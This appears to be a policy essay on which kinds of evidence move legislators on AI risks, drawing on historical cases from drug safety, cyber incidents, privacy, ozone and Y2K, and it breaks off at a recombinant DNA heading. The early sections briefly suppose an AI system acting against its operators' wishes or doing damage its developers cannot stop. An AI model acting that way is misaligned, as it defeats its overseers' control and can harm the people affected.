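# What Kinds of Evidence Persuade Legislators About AI Risks

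## How legislators receive evidence, and what counts as persuading them

Legislators writing laws on artificial intelligence (AI) have to judge dangers that few of them have the training to assess. Some harms are already familiar, such as chatbots inventing facts and people using image generators to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. Others have not happened yet, or not on any scale. For example, an AI system might help someone build a biological weapon, or act against the wishes of the people who run it. Members of the US Congress, whose hearings leave an unusually full public record, learn about these dangers from witnesses, aides, officials, lobbyists and research agencies.

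Legislators receive many kinds of evidence from many kinds of people. They may hear about past incidents, watch staged demonstrations of what a system can do, read test scores or listen to expert forecasts. People who want to pass or block a law have to guess which kind will persuade legislators, as others did with medicines, ozone and computers long before AI. Persuasion is also hard to define, since a senator may attend a hearing, come away alarmed and say so on television, but never vote for a law to address the problem.

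### The channels

Committee hearings are the most visible way legislators receive evidence, and committees control nearly all of the process. Nobody can testify in the Senate without an invitation. Committee staff look for candidates and often interview them first, according to *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's research agency. Committees generally try for a range of views but may invite witnesses who all share one view. Senators of the minority party have a right to call their own witnesses on at least one day, but they rarely invoke it formally because the two parties usually agree on the list. Committees can also subpoena reluctant witnesses, which they do mostly in investigations.

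Much of the substance of a hearing is in writing. Witnesses file written testimony of almost any length, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead, and then summarize it briefly aloud. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026) explains that aides often draft senators' questions. Some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness until every senator has had a turn. Senators can send further questions in writing afterwards, and the published record may include the answers, along with letters from people who did not testify.

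The Senate's early hearing on the coronavirus, on 3 March 2020, ran much like this. The Senate Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) Committee's *An Emerging Disease Threat* (2021) is its printed record. The chairman, Lamar Alexander, said his one goal was accurate information, then went through the careers of his four witnesses, all senior government health officials. Susan Collins of Maine asked the head of the Food and Drug Administration whether a bill she had already introduced would help. Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked what more the officials would need to expand remote care, and one of them asked if he could get back to her. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska submitted three long written questions, but a footnote records that the witnesses sent no written responses.

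Staff do much of this work, and much more that never appears in a transcript. Kirshenbaum (2024), a doctoral dissertation on senior congressional aides, describes them as critical influencers who draft legislation, make recommendations and connect members with scientific knowledge. Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist, spent a year as an AI advisor in Senator Mark Kelly's office. In *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025), she lists her duties: analysing other people's AI bills, thinking up new ones, finding partners in the other party, and meeting constituents, companies and federal agencies. Someone in her position has usually screened an argument about AI risk before it reaches a senator.

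Private briefings let members ask questions without an audience. Two Senate committees held one on the coronavirus for all senators on 24 January 2020 (Senate Health Committee, 2020), more than five weeks before the public hearing. Officials told the senators to expect more American cases but said they needed no extra money for now, and most senators came out satisfied, according to The Hill's *Top health officials brief senators on coronavirus as infections spread*. The Senate tried the same approach for AI on a larger scale, holding nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023, each with more than twenty experts from industry, universities, unions and elsewhere. Besides the experts, only senators and staff could attend, Wagstaff notes.

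Congress also employs its own researchers. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) answered about 75,000 individual requests from congressional offices in fiscal year 2024 and wrote about 2,500 confidential memos, according to *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, an article in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter on the workings of Congress. Its *Artificial Intelligence* list of products covers topics from chatbot companions to the antitrust law that governs safety cooperation between companies. But the agency is cautious. Since 2004 its managers have told staff to stay neutral in public, and a former analyst, Kevin Kosar, recalls a period when analysts could not end a report with a section headed "conclusion". A member can get a good answer from CRS about what a bill would do, but perhaps not about how worried to be. Until 1995 Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment for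 questions of that kind. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took up technology assessments in 2002.

Legislators also hear from lobbyists. More than 3,500 of them, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, reported working on AI at least once in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI*. Clients paid them almost $130 million for that work, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Those clients include hospitals, banks, media companies and defence firms as well as AI developers. Spending seems to rise with the threat of legislation. The Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a jump in spending in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of tighter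 rules. Meta alone spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

AI tools are the newest channel for evidence. ChatGPT accounts for nearly 90% of House offices' visible spending on AI tools, according to *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026). An aide with an hour to prepare a briefing on AI companies may well start with ChatGPT, which one of those companies makes.

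### Four kinds of evidence, and the people who bring them

An incident is a real event in which a technology caused harm or escaped its operators' control. Wagstaff uses the well-known case of lawyers who gave a court precedents that a chatbot had made up. A near miss is an incident that did little harm but shows how a larger one could happen. If a judge spots the invented precedents before ruling, the event is closer to a near miss.

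A demonstration is a staged showing, live or recorded, of what a technology can do. For example, a researcher might copy a senator's voice from a short clip and play the copy for the senator.

A benchmark is a standard test that scores AI systems so that people can compare them with each other and over time. For example, a fixed set of virology questions can show whether this year's model answers more correctly than last year's did. Congress has had a rough in-house version. CRS director Karen Donfried told a House committee in June 2026 that her staff had tried six language models on summarising bills and that none had succeeded, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*.

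An expert forecast is a specialist's estimate of what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability. An AI researcher might tell a committee that there is a one-in-ten chance that by 2030 an AI system will do serious damage that its developers cannot stop. Warnings tend to be less specific. After the January 2020 briefing, Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious-disease official, told reporters that the risk to the United States was very low "right now" and that they should watch for sustained spread from person to person. He gave no date or probability, but he did identify what would change the assessment, which many people giving warnings do not. An insider warning is a public statement of danger by someone who works, or recently worked, at the company concerned.

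Who presents the evidence matters, as well as what kind of evidence it is. A professor who says that a new model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus is independent, but may never have seen the unreleased model. The head of the company has seen it, but listeners may take the statement as a confession or as advertising. A departing employee has also seen it and gives up a job to say so, though a grievance may bias the account. A parent is in little position to make the claim, but can speak about a child's experience with a chatbot with more authority than any of the others. Alexander evidently thought credentials counted in 2020, when he said of his witnesses, "For these professionals, this is not their first rodeo," before any of them had spoken.

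It is hard to compare how well different kinds of evidence persuade legislators, because different speakers tend to bring different kinds. Parents bring incidents, professors bring forecasts, and company heads bring demonstrations and scores. *Hearings on the Hill* (Ban, Park and You), a study of congressional witnesses from 1961 to 2018, found that officials and think-tank researchers gave the most analytical testimony, while unaffiliated citizens gave more personal testimony. So if a committee responds to a bereaved mother and ignores a table of test results, it may be responding to the incident she describes or to the mother herself.

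### From attention to law

A legislature's response to a risk can go through five stages: members notice the risk, come to believe it is real, take a public position, introduce a bill, and enact a law. Evidence that influences a member at one stage may have no effect at the next.

Attention is the easiest response to measure. Ban and colleagues counted two congressional hearings that mentioned "coronavirus" in all of 2019, thirty-nine in February 2020, and more than fifty in the first two weeks of March. Members' beliefs lagged behind their attention. Alexander held a full hearing on the virus and still said there that most people in the United States were at low risk. Members also take public positions at different times. Josh Hawley of Missouri wrote to the administration on 24 January to ask whether it should restrict travel from affected parts of China, when most of his colleagues were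 still content with the official response.

Any senator can introduce a bill, but enacting one normally takes committee approval, a majority in each chamber and the president's signature. Wagstaff describes what gets in the way. She wrote a bill for a national campaign to teach consumers what AI can and cannot do, then looked for a Republican to lead it with Kelly. One office replied that Kelly did not sit on the right committee, another was putting its effort into a different AI topic, and another asked whether the bill could cost nothing. In the objections she lists, no office disputed that the public understands AI poorly. Kelly and Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the bill in July 2024, and it went no further in that Congress. A merged version followed in May 2025, without the national strategy or any money, and was still waiting on the Commerce Committee that July.

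A moving hearing is therefore a poor predictor of whether a law will be enacted. A hearing needs a willing chair and a good witness, and it can change what members notice and believe. Enacting a law also depends on committee seats, money and time on the legislative calendar. Better evidence about the danger may do little to change these, except by making members care enough to commit them to the issue.

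### Why cause is hard to show

The coronavirus hearing is not a clear case of testimony producing a law, because Congress was already working on an emergency spending bill before the first witness spoke. Alexander said in his opening statement that the Senate would probably vote on the money that week, and Patty Murray, the committee's senior Democrat, was already thanking colleagues for working quickly on the package. The House introduced and passed the bill the day after the hearing by 415 votes to 2. The Senate followed by 96 to 1, and the president signed it on 6 March, according to the Congressional Research Service.

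Fauci was the leading messenger both in January, when officials said they needed no more funding, and at the later hearing. In between, American cases had risen from two to about a hundred, with six deaths. This suggests that the worsening outbreak, rather than the speaker, persuaded legislators. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the administration had by then asked for money itself, and other things were happening on the day of the hearing. The vice president was due to brief senators of both parties over lunch, and according to the Congressional Record (2020), a senator complained on the floor that Fauci, originally on the programme, was no longer coming. Because many events happen close together in a crisis, a researcher cannot test whether the law would still have passed without one of them.

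Bills also tend to be older than the events that people credit for them. Collins and Tina Smith of Minnesota introduced their bill on drug shortages on 29 October 2019 (LegiScan, *Mitigating Emergency Drug Shortages Act*, 2019), before anyone had identified the virus that causes COVID-19. The bill was still in committee on 2 March 2020, when *COVID-19 a fulcrum to push MEDS Act through Congress* (Serebrov, 2020) described the fresh pressure to pass it. It never left committee under its own name, but Congress put parts of it into the large relief package that became law on 27 March (Office of Senator Susan Collins, *Senators Collins and Smith's Bill to Prevent Drug Shortages is Now Law*). The pandemic plainly helped those provisions become law, but it cannot explain why the bill was written. Smith's own case rested on a statistic, more than 200 drug shortages in 2018, which quite possibly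 prompted the bill.

Committees also choose their witnesses. A committee that already wants a law can invite people who will argue for it, so alarming testimony may be a result of the members' views as much as a cause of them. For this reason, Ban and colleagues treat testimony as the product of a selective search.

Legislators' own explanations can't settle what persuaded them, because legislators give reasons that suit them. At the end of a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023, Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut thanked the witnesses and said he could "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had testified earlier. His remarks may have shaped Blumenthal's proposals, or Blumenthal may already have had the proposals and found remarks to match. Either way, he would have had reason to cite the testimony, since expert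 support makes a bill look sounder.

Hearing records, accounts of briefings, and experiments each help with different parts of these problems. Hearing records show whom a committee chose to hear, what the witnesses said, and what members wanted the public to see them asking, but not what members privately believed. Accounts of briefings come closer to showing that, but they depend on the people who were in the room. After the January 2020 briefing, for example, Hawley said that officials had not ruled out travel restrictions, while Fauci told reporters that he did not think they were even considering a travel ban. Many private exchanges leave no account. "No one is ever going to know what any of you asked CRS," Donfried promised House members, and congressional offices discourage their staff from answering surveys, as First Branch Forecast points out. Experiments, in which researchers randomly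 give different evidence to different legislators, are the best of the three at isolating cause, but they usually measure an opinion or a small action rather than whether a law passes.

There are four competing explanations of what moves legislatures to act. The first is that harm does, so laws usually follow disasters. The second is that credible warnings can be enough if the right people give them and legislators have something practical to do in response. The third is that legislators have to see a danger for themselves, in a demonstration or a test result, before they treat it as real. The fourth is that party, interest and timing determine what legislators do, and they pick evidence that fits their position.

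## The view that harm moves legislators: laws that followed disasters

Scholars of regulation often trace new laws to disasters. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, call the idea commonplace. In the usual story, a tragedy or scandal outrages the public by showing what can happen in an unregulated market, and elected officials respond with a law.

The best evidence that harm moves legislators comes from bills that sat in Congress for years and then passed within months of a disaster. If the sponsors, most of the members and much of the text stayed the same, the disaster is the obvious candidate to explain why the bill passed. There are also good reasons to expect harm to persuade legislators when other evidence fails. A senator needs no training in pharmacology to understand that a medicine has killed a child, and after the death the danger is no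 longer speculative. Voting no becomes riskier too, because voters may blame the member for the next death.

### Kingdon's window and Birkland's focusing events

The best-known account of why the timing of a disaster matters comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams. The problem stream holds the many conditions that compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists, aides and interest groups work on proposals, often for years and often before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of party control, the demands of organised interests and the national mood. A law becomes possible when someone joins the three streams during what Kingdon called a window, an opportunity that DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting.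 Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. They keep a proposal ready and attach it to whichever problem has just become urgent.

In Kingdon's account, disasters enter through the problem stream. Statistics and reviews of existing programmes do too, but he thought they often failed to get attention without a push from a crisis. His claim is more modest than the view that harm moves legislatures, because a disaster may lead only to hearings if nobody has a workable proposal or the politics are hostile.

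Thomas Birkland turned Kingdon's loose idea of a focusing event into something researchers could measure. His definition, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) quote in full in *During Disaster*, covers an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm, and concentrates the harm on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public must also learn of it at almost the same time. This condition matters because officials and companies who hear of a problem early have time to prepare their own account of it. Near misses can qualify because they can reveal the possibility of future harm. Birkland writes of "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention one will attract.

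Disasters seem to have more effect on legislation when an organised group already has policies to promote. Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His lecture slides, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, relate the attention a disaster receives to media coverage, deaths and damage, the area affected, the people who mobilise to speak about it, and the tone of the debate over existing policy. This model fits earthquakes better than hurricanes, which Birkland explains by saying that earthquakes involve more politics. Seismologists and engineers had a federal earthquake programme to defend and improve, so they could use hearings to argue about how to reduce damage from the next earthquake. Hearings on hurricanes mostly concerned relief money.

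The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989 is the clearest example in this literature of a disaster leading to legislation. DeLeo and colleagues credit it with ending a long deadlock in Congress, which passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year. School shootings get enormous attention but do not often lead to new policy. On an issue as divided as guns, each side promotes its own account of the problem, and attention alone does not resolve the disagreement. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research finding that a single event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy, and that such opportunities tend to come after experience with a problem has accumulated.

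Some researchers doubt that the coronavirus pandemic counts as a focusing event, since experts had expected something like it and it unfolded over months. When a danger develops slowly, rising case counts and similar figures usually draw attention to it, as a sudden shock would in other cases. Some AI harms, such as chatbots inventing facts, also build up gradually.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide and the 1938 drug law

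In the early 1930s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforced a 1906 law that let companies sell almost any medicine without testing it. Supporters of a stronger law brought a bill to Congress in 1933, and the FDA put together an exhibit of harmful but legal products, which a reporter named the American Chamber of Horrors. It included an eyelash dye that had blinded at least one woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed people. The bill still languished for five years, according to the FDA's history, *Part II: 1938, Food, Drug, Cosmetic Act*.

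In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell sulfanilamide, a new drug against infections, as a liquid. Its chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance and sent out 633 shipments, starting in early September. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that doctors in Tulsa told the American Medical Association of deaths on 11 October, and that the FDA then assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to find the remaining drug. They and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. The unrecovered drug killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

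The case also made it easy to see that the law allowed companies to sell an untested poison. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. Ballentine notes that if the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no charge to bring. Franklin Roosevelt signed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the first reports of deaths. It included a section, added after the disaster, that required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

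This is about the best evidence for the harm view, since the disaster both revived the bill and changed its contents. But other drugs had already killed people while the bill was pending. The FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, reminded the public in 1937 that dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness, and that cinchophen, a drug for rheumatism, had destroyed people's livers. The same bill would have helped those victims, but Congress did not pass it. Their injuries came from several products over several years, whereas the elixir was one company's product and killed its victims within weeks. The bill was also closer to passing by the time of the elixir deaths. According to Ballentine, most of the arguments over it had been resolved by 1937, though it had stalled anyway.

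### Thalidomide and the 1962 amendments

Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee, began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he thought medicines cost too much. His witnesses described huge markups. One former company executive complained about misleading advertising and added that some of the products did not work, which caught people's attention. John Swann, the FDA's historian, tells the story in an interview, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. When Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961, the industry, the American Medical Association, many medical researchers and some of his own party opposed it, and the White House did not support it.

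Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, refused to approve a sedative called thalidomide, which companies were already selling in more than forty countries. She found the safety evidence thin and kept asking for more despite heavy pressure from the manufacturer. In November 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects in babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. It eventually harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide.

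Congress did not act on the news at first. In the spring of 1962 Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the FDA and then Congress about the injured babies she had seen in Europe. The New York Times and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but the story faded. By July, Kefauver's bill was struggling, so he and his staff gave the Washington Post the story of how Kelsey had kept the drug off the American market. The Post put it on the front page, and newspapers around the world followed. In August President Kennedy warned Americans to check their medicine cabinets, because the manufacturer had already given the drug to more than 1,000 doctors in a supposed trial. Both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October, and Kennedy signed it eight days later, according to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

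The United States escaped most of the harm from thalidomide. Doctors there tied 17 births to the drug, and in about seven of those cases the parents had obtained it abroad. The number of pregnant women who took it in the trial is uncertain. Swann puts it above 600, while Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, gives at least 207. Members of Congress had already heard about the harm abroad from an expert who had seen it herself. The July story added an American heroine, a company that had pressed her to approve the drug, and the possibility that readers had the pills at home.

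The law's contents are hard to explain as a simple response to harm. Its most important provision required companies to prove that a drug worked. Thalidomide did work as a sedative, but it was unsafe, and the FDA could already reject unsafe drugs under the 1938 law, as two critics of the amendments, Hooper and Henderson, point out in a passage that Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes. Kelsey had used that law to hold the drug back. The demand for proof that medicines work came out of Kefauver's hearings, before most Americans had heard of thalidomide.

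Hooper and Henderson's point has limits, because some of the 1962 law's provisions did respond to the thalidomide scandal. Under the 1938 law, a company could start selling a drug if the FDA failed to act within 60 days, so Kelsey had to keep sending the application back. The 1962 law required the agency's explicit approval. It also tightened supervision of drug trials and required the consent of the patients in them, after a "trial" had put millions of thalidomide tablets into circulation. The FDA drafted provisions aimed at preventing another such disaster, and Kefauver added them to his bill.

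Kefauver lost most of what he had originally wanted. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that the final text dropped most of the provisions meant to increase price competition. So the thalidomide disaster got only part of an existing bill passed. The parts that survived were the ones a sponsor could present as protection against another such disaster, which was harder to do with measures to make medicines cheaper. They included the requirement to prove that drugs are effective, even though it would not have prevented the thalidomide disaster.

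The bills already waiting in committee may therefore be a better guide to the law that follows a disaster than the disaster's causes are. The disaster influences when Congress acts and how much opposition it meets, but it influences what the law says less than one would expect.

### Colonial Pipeline and the 2022 cyber reporting law

In May 2021 criminals based in Russia broke into the systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for five days. Drivers faced shortages and higher prices, a school district in North Carolina cancelled a day of in-person classes, and Colonial paid the criminals about $4.4 million, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee (2021).

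The Congressional Research Service's *Colonial Pipeline* (2021), written within days of the attack, notes that hackers had disrupted customer systems at four large gas pipeline companies in 2018, and that an earlier ransom attack had shut a pipeline in 2020. The director of national intelligence had also warned Congress in 2019 testimony that a long disruption was possible. None of this led Congress to pass a law requiring companies to report attacks.

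A proposal for incident reporting already existed, though. Congress had set up the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, led by a senator and a congressman, to recommend a strategy against serious cyberattacks. The commission's *Legislative Proposals* (July 2020) turned its recommendations into 54 draft texts. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement*, the commission proposed making operators of critical infrastructure report incidents to the government. After the pipeline attack, Yvette Clarke, a Democrat from New York, led a bipartisan House bill on the subject. A fact sheet from the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats cited Colonial as a reason for the bill, along with SolarWinds, an earlier hack that had reached nine federal agencies.

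Sponsors planned to put the measure in the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Negotiators dropped it in December 2021, which shocked lawmakers and industry, MeriTalk reported. Some Republicans had objected to its scope, and the sponsors settled those objections too late. According to The Record's *Cyber incident reporting backers pledge to resume push*, the sponsors tried again in early 2022 with no particular bill to attach it to. "Whatever vehicle we can find to get it, we're going to get it," said John Katko, the committee's senior Republican.

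Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. On 15 March the president signed a spending bill that included, starting on page 2,524, the *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022*. *A New Era of Cyber Incident Reporting and Cybersecurity Regulation* (Gonzalez, Remaley and colleagues, 2022), written by lawyers who advise on the subject, credits the invasion rather than any cyberattack with launching the new policy. This is plausible, because the measure had already failed to pass once after the Colonial Pipeline attack. That attack probably explains why the measure had so much support by December, but not why it passed in March. The spending bill also mattered, because the measure's sponsors had been looking for a bill to attach it to.

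The remedy again fitted the incident only loosely. Colonial's chief executive told senators that the attackers had got in through an old remote-access account protected only by a password, and a duty to report attacks does not fix weak passwords. Supporters of the duty argued that reports would help the government warn other companies. The law also does not bind anybody yet, because companies will have to report serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 only once the responsible agency finalises the rule. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the rule was still awaiting White House approval on 10 November 2026, five and a half years after the pipeline shut. Within a month of the shutdown, the Transportation Security Administration had used its existing powers to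 order pipeline operators to report attacks.

### Incidents that led to no comparable law

In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The data came from a personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Facebook later put the number of users affected at up to 87 million. The revelation was a good candidate for a focusing event by Birkland's definition, and members of Congress paid attention. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, answered questions from senators and then House members over two days in April.

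By the end of 2024, more than six years after the Facebook data scandal, Congress had not passed a general privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion in 2019 under powers it already had. A bipartisan privacy bill passed a House committee by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House. The parties had long disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws and whether individuals should be able to sue. In April 2024 Congress barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to Russia, China and other adversaries, but that law responded to fears about foreign governments and did not cover the kind of data sharing Facebook had allowed.

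California's legislature reacted differently to the same incident. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, had already written a privacy measure that he planned to put on the state's November 2018 ballot. After the scandal, Facebook stopped funding the campaign against it. At the end of June, legislators passed a privacy act with no votes against, in exchange for Mactaggart withdrawing his measure, which would have been much harder to amend later. The act's text mentions Cambridge Analytica. The facts of the scandal were the same in Sacramento and Washington, so they cannot explain the difference. California had a finished proposal and a deadline, and companies there had reason to prefer a bill to the ballot measure. The act later became an obstacle in Washington, where House speaker Nancy Pelosi objected in 2022 that the federal bill would weaken it.

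A list of safety laws doesn't show how often disasters lead to laws, because it leaves out cases like Cambridge Analytica, after which Congress passed no law. Suppose that Congress passed ten safety laws in twenty years, each after a different disaster, and that there were 200 disasters in those years. Then 100% of the laws followed a disaster, but only 5% of the disasters led to a law. A campaigner wants the second figure, and can only work it out by also counting the disasters that didn't lead to a law.

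Working backwards from a law also makes it too easy to find a cause. With ten disasters a year, nearly any law would follow one within a few months, even if disasters had no effect. The 2022 cyber law had at least four possible causes: SolarWinds, Colonial, a wave of other ransom attacks, and a war. To isolate the effect of disasters, a researcher would need to compare how often similar bills pass with and without a recent disaster. The drug laws come closest to that comparison, because the bills had stalled before the disasters and passed soon after. But these are only two cases, and they are famous partly because the bills became law.

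### What separates the two groups

| Incident | Victims | Who took the blame | Proposal ready? | Opposition after the incident | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, 1937 | 105 dead in a few weeks | One company | Bill in Congress since 1933 | Weak | Law in about 8 months |
| Thalidomide, 1962 | 17 births in the US, thousands abroad | One company | Bill since 1961 | Collapsed | Law within 3 months of the Post story |
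| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Drivers along the East Coast | A criminal gang | Proposal since 2020 | Dispute over scope, then settled | Law in 10 months, rule still pending in November 2026 |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 (Congress) | Up to 87 million users, few aware of any injury | Facebook, a consultancy and a researcher | No agreed bill | Strong | No general privacy law by the end of 2024 |
| Cambridge Analytica, 2018 (California) | The same | The same | Ballot measure | Weak, because of the ballot measure | Law in about 3 months |

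Identifiable victims and a clear culprit help, but they do not seem to be enough. School shootings have both and rarely produce laws. Victims and culprits do not always seem necessary either, since the pipeline attack hurt no one in particular and its culprits were beyond the reach of American regulation. Victims probably matter most in the early stages, when legislators have to notice a problem and believe it is real. Parents whose children came to harm after talking to chatbots can give a committee both a victim and a company to blame, which nobody can do for a catastrophe that has not happened.

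A ready proposal looks closer to a requirement. There was one for every incident in the table that led to a law, and Congress had nothing comparable when the Cambridge Analytica story broke. But a proposal can go unpassed for years despite an obvious harm, as the drug bill did while dinitrophenol was blinding people.

The remaining condition is opposition, which best distinguishes school shootings from poisoned medicines. It is also the easiest condition to misuse, because a disaster can itself weaken the opposition, and an analyst who knows the outcome will be tempted to describe the losing side as weak all along. In the spring of 1962, after Taussig had told Congress about the injured babies, the drug companies and the doctors' association still looked strong enough to beat Kefauver.

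## The view that credible warnings can be enough: action before the harm

People who think that credible warnings can be enough rely on cases in which Congress acted on predictions of harm. It legislated to protect the ozone layer in 1977, when nobody had yet reported any damage to it, and it passed two laws about the Year 2000 computer bug before 2000. Predictions would seem less likely to persuade Congress than evidence of actual injuries, and even that evidence can fail. Helen Taussig could not get Congress to act on thalidomide in the spring of 1962, although she had seen the injured babies herself.

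Two other warnings help test whether a trusted messenger and a practical remedy are enough to persuade Congress to act. In the 1970s, biologists raised an alarm about their own experiments, and Congress came close to passing a law. A climate scientist's testimony in 1988 drew wide attention, but Congress passed no major climate law for another 34 years.

### Ozone

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Plans for supersonic airliners made it a political concern in the United States in the early 1970s, according to *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion*. In June 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, described a larger threat in the journal Nature. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in many spray cans and refrigerators, are so stable that they drift up to the ozone layer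 intact. Ultraviolet light there breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone without being used up, so a small amount can do a lot of damage. Molina and Rowland inferred this threat from chemistry and production figures, since nobody had observed a loss of ozone.

Rowland and Molina decided to campaign for a ban on consumer products that used the gases. Industry fought back, and a trade journal, Aerosol Age, speculated that Rowland belonged to the KGB, according to the University of California, Irvine, where he taught. Some other scientists thought he was going too far based on a hypothesis.

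Rabin explains in *Ozone Depletion Revisited* that the government asked the National Academy of Sciences to check the theory and assess the likely harm. The Academy found strong support for the theory in its 1976 and 1977 reports. According to the reference website History of Information, one forecast from the period was that if production grew by 10% a year until 1990 and then levelled off, the world would lose 5 to 7% of its ozone by 1995 and 30 to 50% by 2050. The forecast included dates and a condition but no probability.

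In August 1977 Congress added a section on ozone to the Clean Air Act, telling the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sponsor research, report back, and regulate unreasonable dangers to the ozone layer. On 17 March 1978 the EPA and two other agencies announced a joint ban on nonessential CFC aerosols, according to EBSCO. They used other laws, so Congress's measure had less to do with the ban than the timing suggests. The ban was also fairly easy because some manufacturers were already switching to other propellants. Aerosols made up about half of world CFC use in 1974, but refrigerators, foams and solvents could go on using CFCs, and world production was soon rising again.

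Twenty countries signed a general agreement to protect the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985. Later that year Joe Farman and his colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe seasonal ozone loss over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on CFCs, followed in 1987. The discovery probably helped bring about those limits, which gives some support to the view that harm moves governments. But talks had started in the early 1980s, and scientists had not yet established that CFCs caused the hole when governments signed the protocol.

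The American measures of 1977 and 1978 are therefore the best evidence for the warning view, because they came at least seven years before anyone reported the damage. Congress replaced its 1977 provisions with much stronger ones in 1990, when the damage was no longer in doubt. Even so, the 1990 law still requires regulators to act on reasonable forecasts of harm. Under US Code's *Authority of Administrator* (2013), the EPA must regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health.

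### The Year 2000 bug

Programmers had long saved storage space by recording years with two digits, which meant that many computers would read the year 2000 as 1900. This warning was unusually easy to check, because everyone knew when the fault would strike and an engineer could often reproduce it by setting a machine's clock forward. The repair was tedious but well understood. It was unclear how many systems people would fix in time, and how far a failure at one company would spread to its customers and suppliers.

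In 1996 Senator Robert Bennett of Utah took up the issue of the Year 2000 computer bug. That year Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan of New York commissioned a study from the Congressional Research Service and urged President Clinton to appoint someone to lead the federal effort. On 2 April 1998 the Senate voted unanimously to create a special committee, with Bennett as chairman. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* records that in June 1998 Bennett said he could not tell whether the bug would be "a bump in the road" or set off a major worldwide recession. The committee's report in early 1999 made fun of talk about the death of civilization but called the problem "very real", according to Baptist Press' *Y2K ‘very real,’ more effort needed to avert disruptions*.

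The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters to companies and agencies. In its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the committee takes some credit for making the Y2K bug a concern of top managers as well as technicians. Congress also provided $3.35 billion in emergency money and passed two laws. The first, in October 1998, limited the liability of companies that shared information about the problem in good faith. The second, in July 1999, discouraged frivolous lawsuits and encouraged companies to fix faults before going to court.

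Neither law required companies to make repairs. Companies had their own reasons to make them, and Congress offered protections they wanted. Trial lawyers opposed the limits on lawsuits, but no industry had an interest in leaving the bug alone. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, according to the committee, so a high total cost does not necessarily stop legislators from acting on a forecast. It seems to matter more whether the people paying would also be harmed by the problem.

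### Recombinant DNA

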